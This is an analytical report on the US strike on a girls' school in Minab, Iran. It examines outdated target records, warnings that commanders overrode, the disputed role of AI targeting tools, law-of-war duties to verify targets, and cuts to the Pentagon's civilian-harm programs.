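The school building had once belonged to the Guard base. According to the Times, the Defense Intelligence Agency's "target coding" still labeled it as military when the agency passed the data to CENTCOM, whose officers used it to create the strike's coordinates.

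The Post's sources disagreed about what US staff thought they were attacking. One said US staff had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another knew of an arms depot nearby on the target list, but did not know whether the force had hit the school by accident or mistaken it for the depot. CNN's sources said the intended target was a Guard naval base.

An automated check limited to the target database would have cleared the school in any of these cases, unless somebody had separately entered it as a protected place, which seems unlikely. A US official told the AP that the people developing targets did not know the building was a school. Wes Bryant, who used to work in the Pentagon office that helped update no-strike lists, said it was well known there that the list was out of date.

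A casualty-estimation program that relied on the military label would have counted nobody in the classrooms, and human reviewers also failed to correct the label. Democratic senator Kaine (2026) wrote in a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, also reports that the building was reviewed several times and that nobody updated the database afterward.

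It is also unclear who was responsible for the update. Each database entry has an agency responsible for keeping it current, and one of the Post's sources thought that for this site it was probably either CENTCOM's intelligence staff or the DIA. The Times reports that CENTCOM officers are responsible for checking the data the DIA sends them and should use recent imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency when that data is old. Investigators were examining all three organizations. Iran's navy had not been a high priority for the DIA, which concentrated on missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea.

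Two Israeli officials told the Post that nobody had cross-checked this target with the Israeli military. Israeli analysts might have known about the school. However, many sites on the two countries' target lists came from Israeli intelligence in the first place, so asking Israel to confirm those sites would not have provided an independent check.

### Signs of a school from above and online

The school was easy to recognize in other sources. The Times, the Post and Reuters each studied satellite images of the site, and together their findings give this sequence:

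| Date | What the images show |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The school building and the base share one compound |
| 2015–2016 | A wall separates the building from the base, and it has its own entrances |
| 2017 | An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth |
| 2018 | Bright murals cover the outer walls |
| 2022 | New walls separate a medical clinic from the buildings around it |
| December 2025 | People are gathered in the schoolyard |

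The Times also noticed that watchtowers near the building had disappeared and that someone had painted a sports field on the asphalt.

Software that compared an image from 2013 with one from late 2025 would very probably have detected the wall and the entrances. Those changes alone are weak evidence of a school, because military forces also build walls. Thousands of sites will change over ten years, and most alerts would be for changes such as new sheds or parking lots. The playground and the murals are much better evidence, but the software would have to recognize them or show them to an analyst who did.

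The military has computer-vision software that compares satellite images in detail. Albergotti (2026) reports in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that reviewers normally look over each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can send the site for this analysis if they notice something odd. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had asked for it at Minab. This order is backwards for an error like this one, because the software examines a site only if a person is already suspicious. It would be more useful for the software to compare images of every fixed target first and for people to look at the ones that had changed.

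Newer imagery alone may not have prevented the error. The Decoder, citing the *New York Times*, reports that the imagery used for the target was seven years old. An image from 2019 would already have shown the wall, the entrances and the murals. If the report is right, someone could have looked at a picture of the school and mistaken it for a naval facility, much as analysts mistook the embassy in Belgrade for the administrative building they expected.

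A formal casualty estimate for this compound that kept to the 90-day limit on imagery should have used pictures about as recent as the December 2025 image in which Reuters saw people in the yard. Nobody has reported whether staff prepared such an estimate.

The school also had a website, with photographs of girls in pink and white uniforms, and an entry in a local business directory, with a picture of a sign reading "Girls School". A program that searched for schools near each target might have found both. The website gave the address as an alley "behind Asef Brigade", a Guard missile unit, so the program would have needed a map of Minab or an analyst who knew the city to match the listings to the right building.

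The result would also have depended on what the program was designed to find. The school belonged to a network of 59 affiliated with the Guard, and some of its pupils were officers' children, but the pupils were still civilians. A program designed to find links between buildings and the enemy, like those that Israeli officers described in Gaza, could have found several here and rated the site as more likely to be military, while one designed to find evidence of a protected use would have treated the same web page as a reason to stop.

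According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want an automated check that compares target data with public services such as Google Maps and refers any mismatch to a person. Such a check would have had a real chance of catching the error at Minab because the public services' information did not come from MIDB. It would not need to be very accurate, since a false alert takes up some of an analyst's time, while missing a school can lead to more than a hundred deaths.

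### The analyst's note from 2019

A US official told the AP that a US intelligence analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the finding did not reach the other staffs and agencies that needed it. According to The Decoder, the analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, using a digital tool not connected to the official target database.

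Accounts differ on how clear the analyst's note was. A note saying that the building was now a school would have given the military what it needed to take it off the target list, while one saying only that the buildings had changed would have given it a reason to look again. Senator Kaine, relying on press reports, says the analyst raised concerns about the military label. Without the text of the note, outsiders can't tell how much blame belongs to whoever failed to read it.

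Under the Joint Chiefs' guidance, even the weaker version might have justified vetting the target again, but the people who could have ordered the vetting never found out.

Automation could have prevented this failure more easily than the others, without any more reasoning ability. A program with access to both systems could have searched for every note within 100 meters of each target and found the analyst's in a second or two. The note was also independent of the target file, because the analyst had looked at the site instead of copying the MIDB label.

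The hard part is connecting the systems. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the official target database. MARS, the planned replacement for MIDB, should make this easier, but it was late.

A link would also need to do more than add a note to the file, because analysts write many notes and a busy targeting officer may not open them. If a note casts doubt on a building's use, the program could suspend the target until a named person resolves the question and records the answer. Two of the seven questions in Kaine's letter cover how analysts can report a concern about a target and what review follows.

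### The warnings that commanders bypassed

In July 2026 CNN reported, citing three sources, that senior officers had received warnings from the database that the intelligence behind some targets in Iran was years out of date. Common Dreams quotes the phrase "needed to be re-vetted". Commanders still put the targets on the strike list. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. CENTCOM declined to comment.

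*Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), a summary of the CNN report by the Turkish news site Harici, adds that the warnings were built into the database used to develop targets, and that a senior officer had to approve each target added to a strike list. Analysts were trying to update thousands of records before the war but could not finish. They began with mobile targets and with sites that posed an immediate threat to US forces. Fixed facilities had a lower priority, so the record for the compound beside the school was still more than ten years old.

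If these sources are right, an automated check worked and commanders overrode it, which is nearly the opposite of automation bias. This would also show a limit to the proposal that software should display the age of its data. An officer who sees that nobody has checked a record for ten years can still decide not to wait.

The commanders had some reason to find the warnings unhelpful. A warning that a record is old does not show whether a barracks has since become a school. If hundreds of targets carry the same warning, an officer may start to treat it as normal. It is unclear how many warnings there were, or whether officers dismissed them individually or approved a whole list at once.

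A second check could have made the warnings more useful. Suppose, hypothetically, that a list contains 800 fixed sites with old records, and an analyst needs two hours to review each one. Twenty analysts on twelve-hour shifts would need almost seven days. If software compared old and new images and found large changes at 80 of the sites, the same analysts could review those in less than a day. They would still miss buildings whose use had changed without visible signs, but a site with a new wall, new entrances and a painted playground would be near the top of the list.

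Lack of time is also a weaker excuse for hitting a fixed building than for hitting a moving truck. The school was in the same place the week before, and the United States and Israel chose the day the war began. According to the Post, the Israeli military said the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites and building target lists. Giving priority to mobile launchers made sense for protecting US forces, but if checking a fixed site was postponed, the strike on it should have been postponed too.

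CENTCOM may also have skipped formal vetting by the intelligence agencies. Three people familiar with the process told the *Post* that some older targets may not have received updated vetting because of the speed and scale of the campaign. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping formal vetting for strikes on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable, according to The Decoder. CENTCOM reviewed its targets beforehand, but nobody has established publicly whether it asked the agencies to vote on this target.

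### Whether AI was to blame

How the school became a target is disputed. The Post reports that during planning for the war, Maven, with help from Anthropic's language model Claude, suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. But Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blamed the people who had compiled target lists over many years. The officials who spoke to the *New York Times* in March also thought new technology was an unlikely cause. A former senior defense official told the Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list.

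The age of the record supports them. If the entry for the compound was more than ten years old in February 2026, it predated Project Maven, which began in 2017. Maven may have passed the error on or raised the compound's priority, but it probably did not create the error. However, US staff added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, and one of the Post's sources did not know whether the school was among them.

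Albergotti goes further and argues that AI probably would not have made this mistake, since it can take in far more information than human analysts and even an internet search might have revealed the school. This is a plausible argument for building such a check, but not evidence that the military had one. By Albergotti's account, the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, not to re-examine fixed ones. The school stayed on the target list even though Maven was in use throughout the planning.

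Others blame the pace the software makes possible. Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London, quoted by MyJoyOnline, said the emphasis on speed and scale leaves "very little time for meaningful verification of targets" and warned that people come to rely on the software. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* describes an account that combines both explanations, in which the military failed to update a database entry for years and a fast, software-supported process then used the outdated entry without enough human review.

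In September 2026 the investigators' position seemed to shift. *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, an article on the French technology site Developpez, cites a Bloomberg report that Pentagon investigators had named faulty intelligence, outdated images and excessive use of Maven as contributing factors. The headline goes further and calls Palantir's AI the origin of the strike. The investigators' reported conclusion is compatible with a human error in the database that people failed to question because Maven presented it. But "excessive use" could also mean that Maven produced more targets than staff could review, and the two problems would need different remedies. The reported finding is stronger evidence than the unnamed officials' impressions in March, but it remains secondhand until the Pentagon publishes the report.

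Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with the strikes on the Kunduz hospital and the aid worker's family in Kabul. The hospital attack predates Project Maven, so removing AI would not remove the problem of wrong records and unread warnings. Using AI to check targets might help, but Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on Maven, told the Post that feeding a model current and accurate data was the biggest challenge. He also told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

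### The investigation by December 2026

After a strike, the US military normally assesses the damage in three stages. Cohen's sources said staff finished the first two within a week, and that these indicated US responsibility. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all relevant imagery and other intelligence to work out what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission. Nobody had ordered the third stage by early July, which the sources called unprecedented for such a notable strike.

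A US official gave Cohen a different explanation, saying the Pentagon had replaced the third stage with a separate investigation by someone outside CENTCOM because the agencies that would normally take part might have contributed to the mistake. That concern is reasonable for the DIA, whose own coding was in question. But one of Cohen's sources replied that the military could have done both at once. The DIA review would not have settled who was at fault, but it could have provided evidence of which records were wrong.

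The outside investigator, a general whom the Pentagon has not named, submitted a first version of the report in April, and CENTCOM has held it since. The US official said the delay was due to further investigation of failures that went back years. Cohen's sources said CENTCOM had limited access to the interviews with those involved to a handful of officers, although the material could have helped commanders still striking Iran avoid similar mistakes.

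Congress has received little information about the strike. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, testified that the case was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) quotes him as saying the investigation was "coming to an end". In June, senators tried to withhold the defense secretary's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted its findings, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026).

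More than two dozen Democratic senators asked on July 13 for an unclassified account within a week (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was ongoing. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate's Armed Services and Intelligence committees, told the AP that Congress had not received enough information. Kaine asked for answers to his seven questions by August 14, and none appear to be public. By comparison, the Defense Department accepted responsibility for the 2021 Kabul strike and gave details in less than a month.

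In late November, *Pentagon Limits Congressional Oversight of Iran War* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relayed US press reports that the Pentagon had barred members of Congress from visiting US bases in the Middle East and restricted the release of information about the war. On December 6, Press TV's *Minab school massacre lawsuit sparks call for justice* (2026) reported a lawsuit over the strike.

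## Whether automated checks meet the legal duty to verify targets

The law of war forbids attacks on civilian buildings, and the building in Minab was a school. The law also requires officers to take steps before firing to find out what a target is, and they can break that rule even if they sincerely believe the target is a barracks. It is less clear when an automated check is enough to satisfy the rule, and when a force may leave one out.

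### The rules on verification and doubt

The most detailed rules are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that expands on the Geneva Conventions. It begins with a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians during military operations, and then sets specific duties for attacks:

- Do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and that it is neither civilian nor under special protection.
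- Take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to avoid civilian harm or at least minimize it.
- Refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
- Cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

The first three duties apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The last is not limited to them, so it also applies to a pilot who sees children in the yard.

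Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, stresses the last phrase because it means planners must assess what the building is now. A database entry is only evidence of that, and weak evidence if it is ten years old.

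Two other rules deal with doubt. Article 50 requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. Article 52 has a narrower rule for places that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If there is doubt about whether the enemy is using such a place for military purposes, the attacker must presume that it is not. This rule is harder to apply to a warehouse than to a school, because armies and merchants both use warehouses.

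These rules help only if somebody has a doubt. If the screen labels a building as a barracks and a program has just cleared it as a target, the officer may have no doubt. If the label is wrong and the program relied on it too, the clearance can keep the presumption from applying without adding any evidence. The protection then depends on the duty to verify, which applies even when nobody is in doubt.

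### Countries outside the treaty

Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the protocol, but both must still follow customary law, the rules that states generally practice and accept as binding. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, considers the duty to verify likely to be customary, both in wars between states and in wars with armed groups. Both countries accept a duty to take feasible precautions, though neither accepts every provision of the protocol.

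For years the United States rejected the presumption of civilian status. The Defense Department's 2015 *Law of War Manual* quoted the protocol's two doubt rules but said customary law contained no such presumption, according to *A Commentary on the Amendments* (2023) from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war center at West Point. The department argued that a presumption could encourage defenders to mix their forces with civilians, putting more civilians at risk. The institute's *A Welcome Change to the Presumption of Civilian Status* (2023) recounts that leading experts called the department's position a "clear error".

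The department changed the text in July 2023. Under the new version, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer*, commanders "must presume that persons or objects are protected" from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. An article in Lawfare argues that the old manual already strongly implied this, since it allowed attacks only on military objectives.

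The new presumption might not have saved the school in Minab. The military label was part of the available information, so an officer who trusted it in good faith could have considered the presumption rebutted. A section on feasible precautions to verify targets, also added in 2023, is more relevant and gives examples. However, when the U.S. Department of Defense announced that section, it also affirmed that the law does not prevent commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments.

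### What "feasible" means

Several countries, including Britain and Canada, declared when they ratified the protocol that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible, considering all the humanitarian and military circumstances at the time.

In its 1987 commentary on the protocol, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the law of war, objected to a broader definition that some delegations had proposed. That definition would have counted anything relevant to the success of military operations, and the ICRC feared that attackers could use it to excuse almost any omission. The ICRC said the attacker has to identify the target in good time. A commander may rely on information from others, but even a slight doubt is a reason to ask for more information or order reconnaissance.

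On Wolf's reading of the definition, a precaution is feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantages, such as delay, extra staff, risk to troops or a greater chance that a real target will escape. The duty to verify therefore differs from the ban on deliberately attacking civilian objects, which applies even when obeying it puts the attacker at a disadvantage.

The result of the comparison can differ between groups of files. If analysts in the invented command found every error, reviewing the 230 cleared files that depend on old records would take about 31 hours for each of their 15 errors. Reviewing the other 695 files would take 1,390 hours, or about 174 hours for each of their 8 errors. The law does not set how many hours of review are justified to prevent one mistaken strike, but the first review would be much harder to call infeasible than the second.

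The best-known official discussion of the standard is the *Final Report to the Prosecutor* (2000), which a committee at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia wrote to advise on whether to investigate NATO's 1999 bombing campaign. The committee called the duty to verify "high but not absolute". It said a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence, and must direct forces to use available technical means to identify targets. But it gave commanders and aircrews some discretion over which resources to use.

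### Whether an automated clearance can be enough

Article 57 does not prescribe a method of verification, and no commander personally inspects every target. If a commander may rely on a tired analyst, they should also be allowed to rely on a program that makes fewer mistakes in tests. Wolf points out that there is no inherent reason for AI to misclassify more civilians than people do. If the program is more accurate, requiring an analyst instead would put civilians at greater risk.

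This is a good argument for using the program, but a clearance may not establish what Article 57 requires the attacker to verify. Finding no entry on the no-strike list suggests that a building has no special protection, but it does not show that the building is a military objective, which the attacker also has to verify. How much a program can help depends on what makes the target military.

| Target | What would make it a military objective | What software could establish | What would still need an answer |
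|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launcher in view of a drone | Its nature | That it is a launcher | Whose it is, and whether civilians are nearby |
| Barracks in an old record | Its nature or use | Whether the site has visibly changed | Whether soldiers still use it |
| Warehouse with nightly trucks | Its use | Its location, and any match with a protected place | What it contains |
| Man in civilian clothes | Membership of an armed group or part in the fighting | Links to known fighters | Whether the links are really his, and what they mean |

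An automated check comes closest to being enough for the launcher, because current imagery shows almost everything that matters. The ICRC's April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* similarly recommends limiting the targets of autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets by themselves, to objects that are military by nature.

A man in civilian clothes is the hardest case. Wolf distinguishes features that make someone a lawful target, such as carrying munitions for an armed group, from proxies that tend to accompany those features. A uniform is a proxy, but usually a very good one. When fighters don't wear uniforms, a system like Lavender has to combine many weak proxies into a score.

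The force then has to choose a threshold. In one of Wolf's examples, people who show every proxy are genuine targets 99 percent of the time, but only half of the genuine targets show them all. If the force accepts people who show 90 percent of the proxies, it will find more genuine targets but also mark more civilians by mistake. The doubt rule in Article 50 does not give a percentage. But if one in ten people above the threshold is a civilian, as the reported check of Lavender suggested, a high score alone seems a poor reason to say there is no doubt.

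Wolf's first precaution is to measure how often the system wrongly marks civilians. Without that figure, a commander can't know whether relying on the system is lawful or how much a further check would help. The ICRC wants states to review the legality of decision-support systems that affect how forces use weapons, much as Article 36 of the protocol requires for new weapons. Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, argue that tests of these systems have to include the officers, screens, command structure and pace of work, because a model that does well on a benchmark can do badly in a hurried headquarters. The companies' standard safety tests for language models do not cover the law of war or support for military decisions.

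A military could defend an imperfect check by citing the tribunal's committee, which wrote that precautions may still be adequate if they work in "a very high percentage of cases". In the invented example, 97.5 percent of clearances are correct, but that still leaves 23 wrong clearances a day at 1,000 nominations and 115 at 5,000. The committee was writing about an eleven-week campaign with about 900 targets, in which staff reviewed files by hand. A check with a high overall success rate can also miss nearly every error of a particular kind, such as a barracks that has become a school. Under the committee's reasoning, it is unfair to condemn a whole system over one failure, but that does not excuse a weakness that a force knows about and could fix.

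### Leaving out a check that exists

Shoker and Dorsey argue that when technology makes additional precautions feasible, it can raise the standard that an attacker has to meet. This could apply to a command that has software for comparing targets with outside maps of schools but doesn't use it. Their argument follows from the committee's reference to available technical means. A well-equipped force has to do more than a poor one because the meaning of "feasible" has always depended on what the attacker has. Similarly, lawyers usually say that a force doesn't have to buy precision-guided bombs, but should use any it has where this is feasible and would spare civilians.

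There are also good reasons not to make every new tool compulsory. A crew whose satellite link has failed, as the gunship's did over Kunduz, cannot use a program at headquarters. A new check may flag so many valid targets that it overwhelms the staff, or it may wrongly clear targets and make the staff less careful. If testing a tool immediately created a duty to use it, some commanders would prefer not to test it.

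The answer therefore depends on the check. Comparing a target with the no-strike list takes seconds, and US rules already require it. Leaving that step out of a planned attack would be very hard to justify if the software and connection were working.

Checking targets against outside maps is a less established practice, but it still seems unlikely to hinder operations much. For fighting in cities, the ICRC has recommended that forces use open online sources to find out where civilians and civilian buildings are, and it thinks AI can probably help collect that information. The recommendation is not binding, but a command that had a tested tool for this check and did not use it on fixed targets would have to explain what it gained by skipping the check.

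The duty to verify targets concerns the attacker's conduct, so an attacker who skips a feasible check breaches it even if a warehouse they strike turns out to hold rocket motors. Outsiders would probably never hear of the breach.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the information exists but the systems are not connected. Before the Minab strike, an analyst had reportedly recorded changes at the site in a tool with no link to the target database, so the officer who prepared the target could hardly have read the note. Yet the committee expected commanders to have an effective system for collecting intelligence, and a system in which a relevant note is lost for seven years is open to criticism. The people who should have connected the databases may not have planned or decided on any attack. The United States could therefore have failed in its duty to verify even if no individual in the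 chain of command did.

### Lack of time and the chosen pace

Verifying a target takes time, and Wolf includes delay among the military disadvantages that an attacker may consider. Delay can forfeit surprise, which can decide a campaign. If a force strikes only half of its targets on the first day, the enemy may hide the rest and use them to kill soldiers or civilians. Analysts who spend two hours checking an old barracks also can't use that time to look for missile launchers. Article 57 doesn't limit the number of targets a day, and commanders have some discretion over how to use their staff.

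If a long queue of targets could excuse a missing check, a force could reduce its duty to each civilian by nominating more targets, which would largely defeat the purpose of the rule. The duty of constant care applies throughout planning, and according to the 1987 commentary, attackers should identify targets in good time. An attacker should therefore consider how many targets it can verify before it decides how many to strike. Shoker and Dorsey argue that speeding up attacks without first understanding where civilians are raises the question of whether a force took precautions at all.

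Whether a check is feasible depends partly on what the attacker would lose by delaying the strike. An hour-long check is usually feasible for a warehouse, but not for a launcher that may fire within minutes. An attacker can reasonably cite a deadline set by the enemy, but a backlog it created itself is a much weaker excuse.

Just Security finds the Minab strike hard to reconcile with the duty to do "everything feasible" to verify targets. The target was a fixed site that US forces could observe, and even unclassified satellite images showed that the building had changed. The best reply is that the adjacent base was an active cruise missile site, as Admiral Cooper testified. That would be a strong reason to attack the missile-related parts of the base on the first day, but it does not explain why the strike had to include a building behind its own wall before anyone had checked what was in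 it.

According to Just Security, three missiles hit the school in succession. If the officers learned after the first that the building was a school and could still have stopped the others, the duty to cancel required them to try. If they had programmed all three in advance and nobody was watching, the question is whether that arrangement met the duty of constant care.

### Whether a person has to judge

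Some lawyers argue that Article 57 requires an analysis but doesn't require a human to do it. A future system might verify targets more reliably than any human staff. Countries that have debated autonomous weapons also have not agreed that the law requires a person to select each target. People would still be responsible under this view, because they chose to rely on the system.

The ICRC disagrees, saying that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful and that the law binds the people who use a system, not the system itself. It took the same position in a 2024 report on the challenges of modern armed conflict. It accepts that machines can do technical tasks and notes that some countries already use computers to estimate civilian casualties. But it calls a person who launches an attack based only on a system's output a "human rubber stamp". It says the person should consider all the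 information reasonably available, including the output.

The wording of Article 57 supports the ICRC's position. In 1977, "those who plan or decide upon an attack" could only have meant people. But for that reason, the drafters didn't need to settle how much of the work people could leave to a machine. The ICRC's position is more convincing for some duties than for others. A program can measure the distance to a clinic, but deciding whether the expected deaths would be excessive requires weighing them against a military advantage, and there is no agreed formula for that.

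Requiring human involvement is not enough if the person has little to decide. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, examine reports of Israel's use of these systems and challenge the idea that they only assist people. Because the systems help identify, select and nominate targets, they can constrain or even exclude human involvement in legally important decisions. An officer with 20 seconds for each name can hardly do more than confirm the system's selection. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* warns that tools marketed as accurate and fast can become a new "guise of protection".

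Wolf describes two ways for a person to catch a system's mistakes. The person can look at some of the same data and judge whether the result seems plausible, or check information the system has not used. The reported voice check on Lavender's targets was of the second kind, though it tested only whether the target was a man. Wolf treats both as possible precautions and would weigh costs and benefits to decide which ones the law requires. The second is far more useful when the main danger is that the check will repeat the system's error, so a brief check of new information may do more to meet the duty than a long review of the original file.

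A commander may rely on a program to compare coordinates, just as commanders rely on staff, and need not repeat every check. But a commander who does not know what the clearance covers has not really judged whether the warehouse is a lawful target.

National policies are vague about whether automated checks meet the duty to verify targets. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the US requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" with Britain's "appropriate human oversight". Neither phrase specifies how long a review should take or what information it should use, and the US directive does not cover software that only recommends targets.

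The most prominent campaign for new rules focuses on autonomous weapons. In August 2026 the UN and the Red Cross renewed their call to regulate these weapons and warned that the world was "dangerously close" to letting machines target people by themselves, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. A ban on such weapons would not apply to software that clears a target for an officer to approve, though the ICRC identifies AI in military decision-making as a separate source of significant risk.

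### Wrong information and personal responsibility

The tribunal's committee considered a strike approved on false information, the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. It found that the embassy was clearly a civilian object, but said that the aircrew bore no responsibility for being given the wrong target. It also said that holding senior leaders criminally responsible would be inappropriate, because officials at another agency had misinformed them. It recommended against an investigation.

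The committee did not rule on whether the United States had failed in its duty to verify, so a commander who cited its conclusion to defend relying on a faulty database or program would be claiming more than it decided. It was advising a prosecutor on crimes by individuals, which required intention or recklessness, not simple negligence. It also worked mainly from public documents and tended to assume that NATO's explanations were honest, although NATO had answered its specific questions only in general terms. The United States apologized and agreed to pay $28 million to China and $4.5 million to the families of those killed or injured.

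The committee also described the coordinate check as circular, as Tenet had. Since then, commanders have had less excuse for treating a match between two copies of the same record as confirmation.

In discussing the Minab attack, Just Security distinguishes between breaking a rule of war and committing a war crime. Attacking a building that is in fact civilian breaks the rule of distinction on its face, though the United States holds that a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is lawful is enough to comply. Failing to take feasible steps to verify the target would be a separate breach. A war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, would require intent and knowledge. The United States has not joined that treaty, and nothing public suggests that anyone in the chain of command knew they were attacking a school.

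Just Security considers a US military charge of dereliction of duty more realistic. Prosecutors would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and willfully or negligently failed to carry it out. They would not have to prove that the service member intended to hit a school.

The warnings that CNN reported in July could strengthen such a case. Just Security, relying on the preliminary inquiry, judged that commanders were unlikely to be criminally responsible for their subordinates' mistakes unless someone had specifically warned them that the school was misclassified. The reported warnings were less specific, but they would have given the officers a reason for doubt while they could still ask for a review. If a warning covered this target and an officer overrode it for convenience, it would be much harder to argue that the military had done everything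 feasible.

An automated check could also make it easier to establish who was at fault. Under customary law, states have to investigate credible allegations of serious violations, but most of the evidence about precautions is secret. Shoker and Dorsey want governments to prove that a system can operate within the law before using it. After a strike, investigators could use the check's log to see which warnings appeared, who saw them and what those people did next. They could also use it to clear an officer who had asked for a review that a superior refused.

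## Independent data and the United States civilian harm reforms

Investigators can use a log to find out who dismissed a warning, but only after the strike. Preventing a strike on the wrong building usually takes information that did not come from the target file. In 2022 the US military began setting up teams to gather such information and to challenge the file's contents. It cut back most of that work in 2025, before completing it.

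### What the reforms added to checking

The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022) set 11 objectives and gave the military until September 2025 to meet them. The department's Instruction 3000.17, *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), turned much of the plan into standing policy. The department presented both as going beyond what the law of war requires, so a commander who ignores one of their steps has not necessarily broken that law.

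Under the plan, each regional or specialized command would have a civilian environment team that would eventually have about four people, such as an intelligence analyst, a specialist in the local population, a civil engineer and an urban planner. The team would describe where civilians live and which services they depend on, drawing on intelligence, open sources, local organizations and foreign governments. It might know that bakeries near the warehouse with the nightly trucks collect their flour before dawn. Targeting software can't take that into account unless someone has recorded it. The team could produce maps for a program to compare with every target, though four people could not review 1,000 nominations a day themselves.

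The plan also called for red teams, reviewers who challenge a command's assumptions, including its identification of targets. They are meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. An analyst who expects rocket motors will see night deliveries as further evidence of them. A red team would ask what a flour merchant's deliveries would look like, and notice that the images fit both explanations. The team still would not know which was right, but it could tell the command what to look for next, such as armed guards or the shape of the crates.

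Commands also had to publish rules on how certain they must be of a target's location and of its function. At Minab, only the target's function was misidentified.

A new data platform would bring together every command's reports and investigations of civilian harm, which the military had never kept in one place. It would also store data on operations not linked to any harm. Investigators could then test the checks on a random sample of all strikes.

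Finally, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence would train staff, advise commands and look for patterns across them. If two commands in different regions both mistook family homes for fighters' staging areas, the center would be well placed to notice. The plan gave it about 30 staff at first and 50 to 70 eventually.

Officials also had to add information about civilians, including population data and the locations of aid organizations, to MIDB and its replacement, MARS. This would fill some of MIDB's gaps, provided each record kept its own source and date. If analysts merged a new report of a school into an old entry for a barracks, they could erase the conflict that should raise an alert.

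The independence of the civilian data also depends on who produces it. According to the DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, the department gave the job to the Defense Intelligence Agency. The agency's coding reportedly labeled the Minab school as military. The analysts producing its civilian data would add little if they started from the same records as its target analysts.

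### How far the work got

The DoD Inspector General found real progress by February 2025, although the department had fully met none of the 11 objectives by the September deadline. The staffing figures for the center come from its unreleased annual report, which The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes. ("War Department" is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.)

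| Part of the plan | Early 2025 | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of civilian life | An agency had the task, but commands' intelligence products did not yet use the results | Many of the dedicated staff at commands had left or moved to other jobs |
| Red teams | The Army had reopened a training school in 2023 | The Army had stopped paying for instructors |
| Data platform | Three of five test releases were complete | The Army had stopped funding it |
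| Center of Excellence | 40 staff | 9 staff |

The reforms had problems before anyone cut them. Hiring was slow, and the steering committee did not say which offices were responsible for each action until December 2024. The inspector general's summary describes the data platform as on track for October 2025, but according to an appendix, users had found it unusable in tests. The platform might well have missed that date even with its funding intact.

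In February 2025, the acting policy chief and the secretary of the Army each proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the center, and the Army also wanted to scrap the plan and the instruction. Ismay and Khan reported in *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm* that staff at the policy office learned that their office and the center would close.

The Advocate reports that in early 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth polled commanders on three options: keep the program with 65 percent fewer staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or eliminate it. Nine chose the first, and none chose elimination. Some offices lost more than 65 percent of their staff anyway. The center lost 78 percent, and The Intercept reports that CENTCOM's civilian harm team went from ten people to one.

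The evidence does not show that these cuts caused the Minab strike. The database entry was out of date long before 2025, and the plan's work on mistaken identification was only partly complete when the cuts began. A team of ten might have had time to compare CENTCOM's fixed targets with a list of schools, but no public evidence shows that it had planned to.

### What the law still requires

The center survived partly because Congress had required it. The defense act for fiscal year 2023 ordered the Pentagon to operate such a center, and an earlier act required a department-wide policy on civilian casualties. In May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the requirement for the center. Congress had not repealed it when the DoD Inspector General reported a year later.

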